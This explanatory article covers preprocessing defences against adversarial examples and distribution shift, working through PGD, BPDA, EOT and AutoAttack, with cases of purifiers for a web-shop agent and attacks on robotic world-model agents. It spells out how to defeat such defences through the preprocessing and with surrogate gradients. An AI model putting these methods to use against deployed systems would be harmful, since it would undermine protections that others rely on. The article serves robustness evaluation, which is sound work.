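# Smoothing and projecting inputs as a defence against adversarial attacks and distribution shift in image and language models

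## What the defence does and what counts as a gain

A preprocessing defence changes an input before it reaches a machine-learning model, to make the model's output more robust. The change can be as simple as blurring a photograph or as elaborate as regenerating it with a second neural network. Instead of computing f(x), the model f now computes f(T(x)), where T is the preprocessing. The model itself stays the same, which is most of the appeal, since the owner of a large model may be unable to retrain it.

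Engineers hope that smoothing or projecting inputs will help against both adversarial perturbations and distribution shift, which are different problems. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make the model fail. In a well-known example from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved every pixel value in a photograph up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store. People see no difference, but GoogLeNet, an image classifier of that year, put the altered photograph in a different class.

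A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on that no attacker has chosen. For example, a network trained on clear photographs may misread a street scene in fog. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test made of such cases. It takes photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories of object, and adds fifteen kinds of damage, including fog, snow, blur and sensor noise, at five strengths each. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), models tend to generalise well as long as new inputs come from the same distribution as the training set, and usually do much worse once conditions change.

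Researchers have tried preprocessing on several kinds of model. A convolutional network passes small filters over an image and builds its answer from local edges, textures and parts. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches of fixed size, turns each into a vector and relates every patch to every other through self-attention (Gupta and Passerone, *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, 2025). A language model assigns probabilities to text, typically by predicting the next word or piece of a word from the preceding text.

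### Smoothing and projection

In its older sense, smoothing replaces each value in an input with an average of the values around it. Gaussian blur, for example, gives each pixel a weighted mean of its neighbourhood, with weights that fall off with distance. Even an unweighted average over nine pixels cuts independent random noise to a third of its size (one over the square root of nine). Averaging leaves uniform areas such as a clear sky unchanged but softens every edge. In its newer sense, smoothing replaces a prediction with an average or a vote over many randomly changed copies of the input. Voting also works for text, where averaging two neighbouring words would be meaningless.

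Projection moves an input to a nearby point in a restricted set, such as the images that a generative model can produce. A purifier is a generative model used in this way to rebuild an input without its adversarial perturbation. The simplest set is a linear subspace, for which the projection can be worked out by hand.

*Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017) proposed to find the subspace by principal component analysis (PCA), a method that looks for the directions along which the data vary most. The defence keeps the k directions of largest variance, on the reasoning that the useful information lies there, and discards the rest as noise. Let the columns of a matrix V be those k directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, and let μ be the mean training image. The projection is then

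T(x) = μ + VVᵀ(x − μ).

*Subspace Defense* (2024) applies the same kind of matrix to a model's internal features instead of the raw input, and reports that this only partly reduces the effect of adversarial examples. The algebra of the projection shows why we should expect a result like this.

### What a projection does to noise and to an attack

Take colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, the format of the much-used CIFAR-10 dataset. Each image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so d = 3,072. Let the defence keep k = 300 directions, and write P for VVᵀ. Because P is linear, a perturbation δ passes through the defence separately from the image:

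T(x + δ) = T(x) + Pδ.

Everything depends on how much of δ is left in Pδ. The usual measure is energy, the sum of the squared entries, written ‖δ‖².

Suppose δ is random noise with no preferred direction. On average its energy spreads evenly over any d perpendicular directions. Each of them holds 1/d of the total, and the k directions that survive hold k/d:

average of ‖Pδ‖² = (k/d) ‖δ‖² = (300/3,072) ‖δ‖² ≈ 0.098 ‖δ‖².

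About 90% of the noise is gone, and this amount varies little from draw to draw. For these numbers, a bound in *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) puts the surviving share between 7.8% and 11.9% in at least nine draws out of ten.

If an attacker builds δ as a combination of the 300 directions, δ lies inside the subspace, so Pδ = δ and the projection removes nothing.

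Most attacks fall between those extremes, and a linear classifier can illustrate where. Suppose the classifier computes a score w·x and decides by its sign. Without the defence, an attacker with a perturbation δ of fixed length changes the score most by pointing δ along w. With the projection P, the change in the score is w·Pδ, which equals (Pw)·δ, so the best direction is Pw. The effects below are for a subspace that lies at random relative to w, as percentages of the largest change the attacker could cause without the defence.

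| Perturbation of the same length | Effect without projection | Effect with projection |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise (typical size) | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Computed on the undefended model | 100% | 9.8% |
| Computed through the projection | 31% | 31% |

Two tests make the defence look stronger than it is. Random noise barely changes the defended model's output, but it barely changes the undefended model's output either. An attack computed on the undefended model loses nine tenths of its effect when the defence is switched on, but an attacker who takes the projection into account keeps 31% of the effect. With a perturbation 3.2 times as long, that attacker regains the full effect, provided that the projection left the clean score unchanged.

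The factor 3.2 is √(d/k), and it also applies to models that aren't linear. Fawzi and colleagues proved that if the boundary between the classes is flat enough, an attacker confined to a random subspace of m dimensions needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as long as an unrestricted attacker's. Random noise must be about √d times as long, here 55 times. In the four image networks they measured, the average perturbation was within 10% of the predicted length, even when the subspace had only a hundredth of the full dimension. Removing 99% of the dimensions available to an attacker therefore makes the required perturbation only about ten times as long, and a perturbation of that size is still hard to see in many images.

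PCA picks the directions in which images differ most, and a classifier must rely on some of these to work at all, so the protection may well be weaker than the formula for a random subspace suggests. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested the idea on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. They trained 26 simple networks, each on a different number of principal components. The most robust network used 25 components, and fooling it took a perturbation nearly three times as long as fooling the one that used all 784. (The formula would give 5.6 for a random subspace, but the comparison is loose because each network had learned from its own projection.) But almost any ordinary convolutional network was more robust than that without a defence. When Carlini and Wagner projected the digits, mapped them back to pixels and trained a convolutional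 network on the result, they found no gain in robustness. Their networks were small and their images simple by present standards, but a perturbation that lies within the subspace passes through the projection unchanged (Pδ = δ), whatever the size of the model.

### Budgets, and two standard attacks

An attacker free to make any change could swap the photograph for another one. A test therefore fixes a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed, together with a way of measuring size. The two common choices are

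ℓ2 budget: √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …) ≤ ε

ℓ∞ budget: the largest |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

The ℓ2 size of a perturbation is its ordinary length. An ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each pixel value separately and lets the attacker change all of them at once. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows each value to move by about 3% of its range. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a perturbation that moves every value by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. Robustness up to an ℓ2 length of 0.5 is therefore little evidence of robustness at 8/255 in ℓ∞, and the two figures are not directly comparable.

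The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, spends the whole budget in one step. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that grows as a model with parameters θ does worse on input x with true label y. Its gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, the direction and rate in which the loss rises. FGSM keeps only the direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

Such a small change has a large effect because the image has many pixels. If a linear score has n weights of typical size m, an attack that changes each pixel by ε shifts the score by εmn, because every change pushes it the same way. Random changes of ±ε mostly cancel and shift the score by only about εm√n. For n = 3,072, the attack shifts the score about 55 times as much as this random noise.

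Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

Here α is the step size and Π returns the result to the nearest point within the budget, which for ℓ∞ means clipping each pixel value. This Π is part of the attack and is separate from any projection used as a defence. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from up to 100,000 random points around an image and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would do much better. Researchers have since been more cautious and often run PGD variants alongside other methods in a fixed suite such as AutoAttack.

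Multi-step attacks can reduce accuracy far more than single-step attacks. Gupta and Passerone attacked an undefended ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network, on ten ImageNet classes with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. Single-step FGSM lowered accuracy from 100% to 89.4%, which on its own would suggest that the network was fairly robust, but multi-step PGD lowered it to 8.4%.

An attacker can account for a preprocessing defence T by replacing the loss L(θ, x, y) with L(θ, T(x), y) and taking the gradient through both T and the model. For the linear projection, this means multiplying the model's gradient by P, which takes one extra line of code. Defences that round, compress or use random numbers need more care. Attackers can use BPDA to replace rounding or compression with a differentiable approximation, and EOT to average over the random draws.

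### What the attacker knows

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, describe a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack), and the attacker's budget is a capability. For a preprocessing defence, the first assumption to examine is what the attacker knows.

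In an unaware attack, the attacker computes the attack on the model without knowing about the preprocessing. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and optimises through it. Carlini and colleagues say that a defence must survive unaware attacks, but that surviving them is very limited evidence that it works. They ask testers to assume, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows the system. A defender may still keep a secret, but it should be easy to replace and impossible to work out from the system's outputs. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input qualify, but the width of a blur hardly does, since an attacker could try the few plausible values.

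Some real attackers may have access to a public model without knowing what defence a company has put in front of it. Testing against an unaware attacker is informative about that situation, but only until someone guesses the defence, and attackers are more likely to guess a defence that has been published.

The names for these attackers vary enough between papers to mislead. Carlini and colleagues use "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including the defence. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026), in *Dithering Defense*, study a defence that rounds colours to a few levels and spreads the rounding error over neighbouring pixels. Their "white-box" attacker knows the model but not the dithering, so the attack is an unaware one, and they call the attacker who knows both "informed". "Grey-box" is used even less consistently. For Gupta and Passerone, it means that the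 attacker does not know the model's architecture and trains a substitute. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), on purifiers for an AI agent that reads web-shop pages, reports "grey-box" robustness and contrasts it with the robustness that remains under an adaptive attack. "Black-box" usually describes an attacker who sees only the model's outputs, but Carlini and Wagner use it for one who knows the type of defence but not its parameters. It is safer to ignore the label and check whether the attacker had the model's gradients and whether the attack ran through the preprocessing.

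### Noise in training and attacks in use

Papers in this field use noise for several purposes and do not always distinguish them. A developer may add noise to the training data, which changes the model's parameters. A defender may add noise to each input in use, as a preprocessing step. A tester may add noise to see whether the model still works with a bad sensor. An attack at test time differs from all of these because the attacker searches for an input on which the finished model fails.

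Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether training on random noise protects a network against an attack. Their network for MNIST digits misclassified 89.4% of FGSM inputs at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25. The error was 86.2% for a network trained with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from every pixel, and 90.4% for one trained with noise drawn uniformly between −0.25 and 0.25. Training on FGSM inputs, a method known as adversarial training, reduced the error to 17.9%. They attribute the failure of random noise to the cancellation described above. Such noise has, on average, no component along the direction that increases the loss, so it rarely produces a hard training example.

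Random trials are also a poor way to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

### The measures

Let g be the complete system, preprocessing included, and let 1[…] equal 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Over n test inputs xᵢ with true labels yᵢ,

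clean accuracy = (1/n) Σ 1[g(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

clean cost = clean accuracy without the defence − clean accuracy with it,

where the clean cost is in percentage points.

Robust accuracy is accuracy on inputs changed by a stated attack within a stated budget. If a tester has a set of attacks, an input should count only when the model survives every one of them:

robust accuracy = (1/n) Σ min over attacks a of 1[g(a(xᵢ)) = yᵢ].

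Accuracy under several attacks can be measured by counting the inputs that withstand every attack or by taking the lowest average accuracy under any one attack, and the results can differ. Suppose that two attacks each leave 60% of inputs correct but break different ones. The lowest average is 60%, but only 20% of inputs withstand both attacks. Both figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, because a better attack could lower them and the failure of known attacks doesn't show that no better one exists.

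Certified accuracy comes at the truth from the other side. A certified radius ρᵢ is a distance around xᵢ within which a proof shows that no perturbation changes the prediction, and

certified accuracy at radius r = (1/n) Σ 1[g(xᵢ) = yᵢ and ρᵢ ≥ r].

For the same inputs and the same kind of budget,

certified accuracy ≤ accuracy under the worst attack ≤ robust accuracy.

The gap between the outer figures measures how much is unknown. Carlini and colleagues also point out that a certificate covers only the inputs it was computed for. Extending it to unseen inputs requires statistical inference.

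Attack success rate looks like robust accuracy turned upside down, but it usually has a different denominator:

attack success rate = (inputs right before the attack and wrong after it) / (inputs right before the attack).

A model with 80% clean accuracy and 60% robust accuracy makes errors on 40% of attacked inputs. If the attack's success rate counts only inputs the model got right before the attack, and the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one, that rate is 20/80, or 25%. Some authors instead count every changed label, and in targeted attacks success normally means reaching the chosen class, so the same experiment can yield quite different percentages.

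For distribution shift the standard figure is the mean corruption error (mCE) of Hendrycks and Dietterich. Let E(s,c) be the model's error rate on corruption type c at severity s, and B(s,c) that of AlexNet, a convolutional network of 2012 that serves as the baseline. Then

CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [B(1,c) + … + B(5,c)]

mCE = 100 × the average of CE(c) over the fifteen types.

AlexNet is the baseline, so it scores 100, and lower scores are better. ResNet-50, a later network, scores 76.7. On clean images its error is 23.9%, which is 55% of AlexNet's 43.5%, so it loses a good part of its lead when images are corrupted. Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative version that subtracts each model's clean error from its error on corrupted images before dividing. By that measure, robustness declined slightly from AlexNet to the ResNets. Both versions average over corruptions that nobody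 designed to fool the model, so a good score is no evidence that the model would do well against an attacker.

### Comparing defences at the same clean cost

Nearly every preprocessing defence has a strength setting, such as the width of a blur, the quality of a compressed file or the number of components kept. A stronger setting destroys more of the perturbation but also more of the image. If a new method is tested at a strong setting and an old one at a weak setting, the new method will have higher robust accuracy, but this is weak evidence that it is the better method. To avoid this problem, researchers can tune each method to lose the same number of points of accuracy on clean inputs, preferably using data kept apart from the final test, and then compare robust accuracy.

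Belousov and colleagues report a case where two settings happen to match exactly. They tested DINOv2, a vision transformer, as a classifier with an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255. The hardest of their unaware attacks, SIA, averages gradients over randomly resized, flipped, rotated or noisy copies of the image, so that the perturbation still works after these changes. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

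| Preprocessing | Clean accuracy | Clean cost | Accuracy under SIA | Share of attacked inputs at which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.89% | – | 0.39% | – |
| Blur | 90.83% | 4.06 | 69.72% | 5.5% |
| Dithering to 3 levels, then blur | 90.83% | 4.06 | 79.55% | 4.9% |
| Strong diffusion denoising | 80.60% | 14.29 | 79.42% | 15.3% |
| Greyscale dithering | 5.11% | 89.78 | 5.24% | 94.9% |

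Blur lowers clean accuracy by 4.06 points with or without dithering, and dithering adds 9.8 points of accuracy under this attack. Strong denoising by a diffusion model, a type of generative model, has about the same accuracy under attack as blur with dithering but loses more than three times as much clean accuracy. The last row shows why the ratio of robust to clean accuracy can mislead. Greyscale dithering keeps 103% of its clean accuracy under attack because the classifier was almost useless before the attack.

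Matching makes a comparison fair. It does not settle whether the winner is worth having, which depends on how often attacks occur. If a share q of inputs carries an attack and all errors are equally bad, the defence pays when q times the robust gain exceeds (1 − q) times the clean cost, that is, when

q > clean cost / (clean cost + robust gain).

Dithering with blur prevents as many errors as it causes when about one input in twenty is adversarial. Many systems see far fewer attacks than that, so for them the defence is worthwhile only if an error under attack does much more harm than an ordinary one. An adaptive attack that reduces the defence's gain in robust accuracy raises the share of adversarial inputs needed to break even.

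### Sixty inputs or a thousand

Strong attacks and large purifiers are slow, so authors often measure robust accuracy on a small sample. If the true accuracy is p and the n test inputs are an independent random draw, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√( p(1 − p) / n ),

and a 95% interval reaches about 1.96 standard errors to either side. At p = 50%, sixty inputs give an interval of ±12.7 percentage points, and a thousand give ±3.1. Cutting the error by half takes four times as many inputs.

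*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* reports that robustness with one setting of JPEG compression fell from 40.0% to 8.3% once the attacker adapted to the defence. The interval around the lower figure runs from 1.7% to 16.7%. These three percentages, 8.3%, 1.7% and 16.7%, correspond to five, one and ten inputs out of sixty. The interval is wide, but a drop this large is clear even in a small sample, while a claimed improvement of five points would not be.

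The formula breaks down near 0% and 100%, where the width of its interval shrinks towards zero. If a defence fails on none of n inputs, a rule of thumb is that its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 5% for 60 inputs and 0.3% for 1,000.

When two defences are tested on the same inputs, they usually agree, and only the inputs where one is right and the other wrong help show which is better. Suppose that on sixty inputs the first is right and the second wrong nine times, and the reverse happens three times. The first leads by 10 points, with an interval of about ±11, so the lead could be chance. With the same proportions on a thousand inputs, the interval shrinks to ±2.7, and chance is unlikely to explain the lead. The percentages for DINOv2 are consistent with a test set of 763 images. At that size, the 9.8-point difference between blur with and without dithering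 has an interval of roughly ±4.3, even without accounting for the images being the same, so sampling error does not explain it. These intervals don't account for a stronger attack, which can lower both scores on the same images.

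## Attacking through the preprocessing step

To attack through a preprocessing defence T, PGD needs the gradient of the loss L(θ, T(x), y) with respect to the input x. The chain rule splits this gradient into two factors:

∇ₓ L(θ, T(x), y) = J(x)ᵀ g.

Here g is the model's own gradient at the preprocessed image T(x), and J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of T, which measure how fast each output value changes with each input value. Standard software can compute g for almost any neural network, so most of the difficulty comes from J(x).

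For a blur or a PCA projection, J is a fixed matrix and the same software handles it. Other preprocessing steps have derivatives that are zero, random or too extreme to use. PGD may then find few adversarial inputs even though many exist. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it makes the measured robust accuracy too high because the attack is broken.

To test the defence, the evaluator first runs an unaware attack, then computes the gradient through the preprocessing step T and inspects it. The gradient may be zero, differ between two runs on the same image, or be vanishingly small or huge. Each problem needs a different repair. The evaluator then attacks again with the repaired gradient and varies the attack's settings to see whether the result holds.

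### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking caused by how a defence is built. They distinguish three kinds in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and present a technique to overcome each.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, typically because the defence contains a step such as rounding that has no useful derivative. Attackers can get around this with BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), which replaces that step with a differentiable approximation when computing the gradient.

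Defences that make random choices produce stochastic gradients. A gradient computed for one random draw may be a poor guide to the next, so attackers use expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over many draws.

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from long computations, such as a purifier that runs a network many times and feeds each output into the next run. The derivative is then a product of many factors. Fifty factors of 0.8 multiply to about 0.00001, and fifty factors of 1.25 to about 70,000. To avoid this problem, the attacker can use reparameterisation, which means looking for a differentiable function h whose outputs the preprocessing doesn't change, so that T(h(z)) = h(z), and searching over z instead of x. Since f(T(h(z))) = f(h(z)), the attacker doesn't need to differentiate through T. If T projects images onto those that a generative model can produce,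 that model can serve as h.

### BPDA on two pixels

BPDA needs a differentiable function S that behaves roughly like T. It then runs as follows:

1. Start from x′ = x.
2. Forwards, compute u = T(x′) with the real defence, and the loss L(θ, u, y).
3. Backwards, compute the model's gradient g at u, and multiply it by the derivatives of S instead of those of T.
4. Replace x′ by Π(x′ + α · sign(result of step 3)) and go back to step 2.

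The simplest stand-in is the identity, S(x) = x, which leaves g as it is.

Suppose an image has two pixels, 0.53 and 0.73, and the defence rounds each to the nearest multiple of 0.2. The model multiplies the two rounded values and subtracts 0.3 to get a score, and its answer is right as long as the score is positive. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.04.

Rounding turns the image into (0.6, 0.8), for a score of 0.48 − 0.3 = 0.18. A tiny change to either pixel doesn't change the rounded values, so every derivative of T is zero. PGD takes the sign of zero and never moves, so a careless evaluator counts the image as robust.

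With BPDA, the attacker uses the gradient of the score at (0.6, 0.8), which is (0.8, 0.6). Both entries are positive, so both pixels should go down. Two steps of 0.02 are enough:

| | Pixels | After rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.53, 0.73 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.18 |
| Step 1 | 0.51, 0.71 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.18 |
| Step 2 | 0.49, 0.69 | 0.4, 0.6 | −0.06 |

Without rounding, the same perturbation would have left a score of 0.49 × 0.69 − 0.3 = 0.038, and no other perturbation within the budget lowers it further. The undefended model therefore withstands every allowed attack here, while the defended one does not. Both pixels happened to lie near a rounding boundary, where rounding turns a change of 0.04 into one of 0.2. Had they been in the middle of a rounding interval, rounding would have removed the perturbation.

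The attacker has to keep the real defence in the forward pass. With the identity in both directions, they would be attacking the undefended model, and the score would stop at 0.038. Athalye and colleagues tried using a stand-in in both directions against two defences and found it useless against one and many times less effective against the other. They also note that BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because each gradient is slightly wrong.

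### EOT and the number of samples

For a defence that draws a random transformation t for each input, each step of EOT is:

1. Draw k transformations t₁, …, tₖ.
2. Compute the gradient of L(θ, tᵢ(x′), y) for each of them, using BPDA if tᵢ has no useful derivative.
3. Take one PGD step along the sign of the average of the k gradients.

This works because the gradient of an average loss is the average of the gradients. The attacker gets one perturbation that raises the loss for most draws, and doesn't need to predict which draw the defence will make.

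Noisier gradients require a larger k. Suppose the gradient for some pixel is 1 on average, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 3. A single draw has the right sign 63% of the time. The average of 20 draws has the right sign 93% of the time, but takes 20 times as much computation. An evaluator short of computing time may use too few draws, which makes the defence look better than it is.

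### Seven of nine defences in 2018

Athalye and colleagues applied these techniques to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers of all nine had claimed, but not proved, robustness against an attacker with full knowledge. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

Five of the seven defences changed the input. The other two were a method that switches off neurons at random and a measure for detecting adversarial inputs. For four of the five, the table compares the accuracy that the designers reported under their own attacks with the accuracy under the new attacks.

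| Preprocessing | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under BPDA or EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding: each pixel value becomes a string of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Cropping, reduced colour depth, JPEG, total variation minimisation or image quilting | over 60% for the strongest | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend: moves the image towards one that a generative model finds more probable | 46% | 9% |

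Total variation minimisation smooths an image after dropping random pixels, and quilting rebuilds it from small patches of clean images. Both are random and non-differentiable, so the attack combined expectation over transformation (EOT) with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). BPDA alone, with the identity function as the approximation, was enough against JPEG compression and reduced colour depth.

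The designers of random resizing dismissed an attack over many resizing patterns as computationally impossible. There are 12,528 ways to scale an image to between 299 and 330 pixels across and place it in a 331-pixel frame. Their own strongest attack used a small fixed set of these patterns, and the perturbation overfitted to that set. EOT draws new patterns at every step, so it doesn't need to go through them all. Its perturbations reduced accuracy to zero, even when an attack counted as successful only if the model was wrong in all ten trials.

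The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces a handwritten digit with the nearest image that a generative network can produce. Reparameterisation found adversarial digits among the network's own outputs, which a perfect projection would have left unchanged. But Defense-GAN searches for the nearest image by gradient descent and finds it only approximately, so it altered these digits. This error protected the model better than exact projection would have. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time, leaving 55% accuracy.

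Both defences without obfuscated gradients were forms of adversarial training. The better one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust. The accuracy of thermometer encoding with adversarial training fell from a reported 80% to 30%, well below that of adversarial training alone. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the training, which used an attack too weak to prepare the network for a stronger one.

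### AutoAttack

Even well-meaning evaluators can easily tune their own attacks badly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore assembled AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. They start with steps of twice the perturbation budget and halve them when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best loss has stopped improving. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes for up to 5,000 queries and keeps those that help. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

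The two PGD versions differ in their loss, and the reason is another form of gradient masking. The usual loss, cross-entropy, has a gradient close to zero when the model is almost certain of its answer. If a developer multiplies all of a classifier's raw scores by 1,000, every decision stays the same, but the computer may round the gradient to exactly zero. The second version therefore uses a ratio of scores:

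DLR = −(z_y − highest score of a wrong class) / (highest score − third-highest score),

where z_y is the score of the true class. Any common factor cancels. (AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.) On one CIFAR-10 network with 81.3% clean accuracy, the cross-entropy version left 79.7% and the ratio version 41.2%.

Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 networks from published deterministic defences. Robust accuracy was lower than published for 48 of them, and more than ten points lower for 13. They also tested nine randomised models, using EOT over 20 draws. One of these defences deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its robust accuracy fell from a reported 40.8% to 18.2%, and from 52.8% to 26.3% when combined with adversarial training. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not a final one.

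### What the RobustBench rules exclude

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, for example on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) admit only classifiers whose gradients with respect to the input are generally non-zero and whose computation contains no randomness or optimisation loop. They argue that defences that break these rules often hamper gradient-based attacks without making the model much more robust, and that no standard test for such defences is reliable.

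These conditions rule out most of the preprocessing that researchers have proposed. Rounding, dithering and ordinary JPEG compression have zero gradients almost everywhere. Random resizing, added noise and purifiers that draw fresh noise can give different outputs for the same input. Defense-GAN contains an optimisation loop. A fixed blur or a linear projection would meet the conditions.

A preprocessing defence's absence from the leaderboard is therefore not evidence against it. A high score under standard AutoAttack is also little evidence that the defence works, since three of the four attacks need a useful gradient and randomness disturbs the fourth as well. The software has a separate mode for random defences, which Croce and Hein limit to the two PGD versions with 20 draws per step. Since 2021 it has also checked automatically for models that the standard mode may not suit. A claim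 that a defence "passed AutoAttack" is hard to interpret without knowing which mode the evaluation used and whether the attack included the preprocessing.

AutoAttack can miss many adversarial examples even on models that meet the conditions. Croce and colleagues describe a network whose designers reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and much of the reduction came from Square Attack. That was suspicious because an attack that does not use gradients should not beat attacks that do. Restarting Square Attack 30 times brought accuracy down to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks. The RobustBench website invites outsiders to submit stronger, tailored attacks, and notes that these are slow to develop and by definition impossible to standardise.

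### When the identity is a poor stand-in

BPDA can fail too. *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (Xiao and Zheng, 2019) defends a classifier by adding strong adversarial noise to its inputs. The noise is computed step by step on a second, fixed network, and the classifier is trained on images with such noise. BPDA broke the defence when the noise was computed in one or two steps, but found hardly any adversarial images when there were more than four. Xiao and Zheng explain that the attacker needs a stand-in for every step and that the errors accumulate. This explanation concerns the quality of the attacker's gradient, so an attacker with a better gradient might still succeed.

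The identity works as a stand-in for the preprocessing step T if T(x + δ) − T(x) is close to δ for perturbations about as large as the budget. Mild filters and compression satisfy this well enough on average, even though the exact derivative of a rounding step is zero. A diffusion purifier, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model, does not. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, mapped how several kinds of preprocessing change a clean image. Averaging filters and JPEG left it nearly unchanged, while diffusion purifiers made larger, structured changes. When they added small random perturbations, many pixels in the purifiers' output shifted in the same direction whatever the sign of the perturbation, which the identity cannot reproduce.

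In the main experiment of this July 2026 study, Wang and colleagues computed perturbations on a surrogate, a diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, and tested them on eight other kinds of preprocessing. The perturbation budget was 4/255, and the same ordinary ResNet-50 classified all the images. The table gives attack success rates for six of the eight.

| Preprocessing | Unaware PGD | Identity backwards | Surrogate's gradient backwards |
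|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 31.4% | 77.6% | 94.2% |
| Noise, then Gaussian blur | 32.8% | 81.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 19.4% | 54.2% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure (diffusion) | 6.0% | 15.8% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff (diffusion) | 5.0% | 15.8% | 58.0% |
| SSNI (diffusion) | 6.2% | 64.0% | 91.2% |

The last two columns come from attacks with the same surrogate, number of steps and number of random draws, so the difference between them is due to the backward pass. For DiffPure, the better gradient quadruples the success rate. SSNI, which adapts the amount of noise to each image, is an exception among the purifiers because even the attack with the crude gradient succeeds on most images. None of these figures comes from an attack computed on the listed defence itself. An attacker with enough memory can take the full gradient through a diffusion purifier and may succeed more often.

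Across all eight, the attack using the surrogate's gradient succeeded on 79.5% of images on average. Wang and colleagues conclude that defences of the same family share weaknesses, so breaking a public one can expose private ones. This is well supported for preprocessing, although the attacker knew the classifier behind it. A company that keeps its purifier secret but uses a public classifier should expect little protection from the secrecy. The evidence is weaker for adversarially trained classifiers. Perturbations computed on one of these classifiers fooled another only 5.8% of the time on average, while they fooled the one they were made for 14% to 42% of the time.

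### Preprocessing for agents that act on images

A controller that misreads one camera image may carry the mistake into its next decisions, whereas a wrong label is a single error. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, June 2026) is a benchmark for agents with a world model. These agents compress what they see into an internal state, learn to predict how that state will change, and use the predictions to choose their actions. The study attacked four agents of the Dreamer family in simulated robotics and control tasks, and tested JPEG compression, median filtering and added Gaussian noise as defences on eight of the tasks.

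Their measure is the share of the lost performance that a defence restores:

recovery = (return with attack and defence − return with attack) / (clean return − return with attack).

If an agent scores 900 without an attack, 300 under attack and 600 under the same attack with the defence on, recovery is 0.5. A negative value means the defence lowered the score under attack. The adaptive gap is recovery under an attack designed without knowledge of the defence minus recovery under an attack that uses BPDA and EOT.

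JPEG and median filtering recovered the most performance under unaware attacks, but both lost much of this benefit once the attacker took them into account. JPEG followed the same pattern in the test on web-shop pages. Gaussian noise had a smaller gap in recovery between unaware and aware attacks, but only because it had recovered little to begin with and sometimes made performance worse. A small gap is therefore a good sign only if recovery is high.

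The benefit also depended on the task. Preprocessing helped most when a robot had to slide a plate, probably because the plate, table and goal remain recognisable in a coarse image. It helped least when the agent had to balance a pole on a cart, where smoothing can blur the thin pole it has to track.

Even the adaptive results may overstate how well the defences work. The multi-step attacks took only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so a pixel could reach the edge of the budget only if every step moved it in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues also average recovery over single-step and multi-step attacks, whereas a determined attacker would use whichever worked best.

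### Checks an evaluator should run

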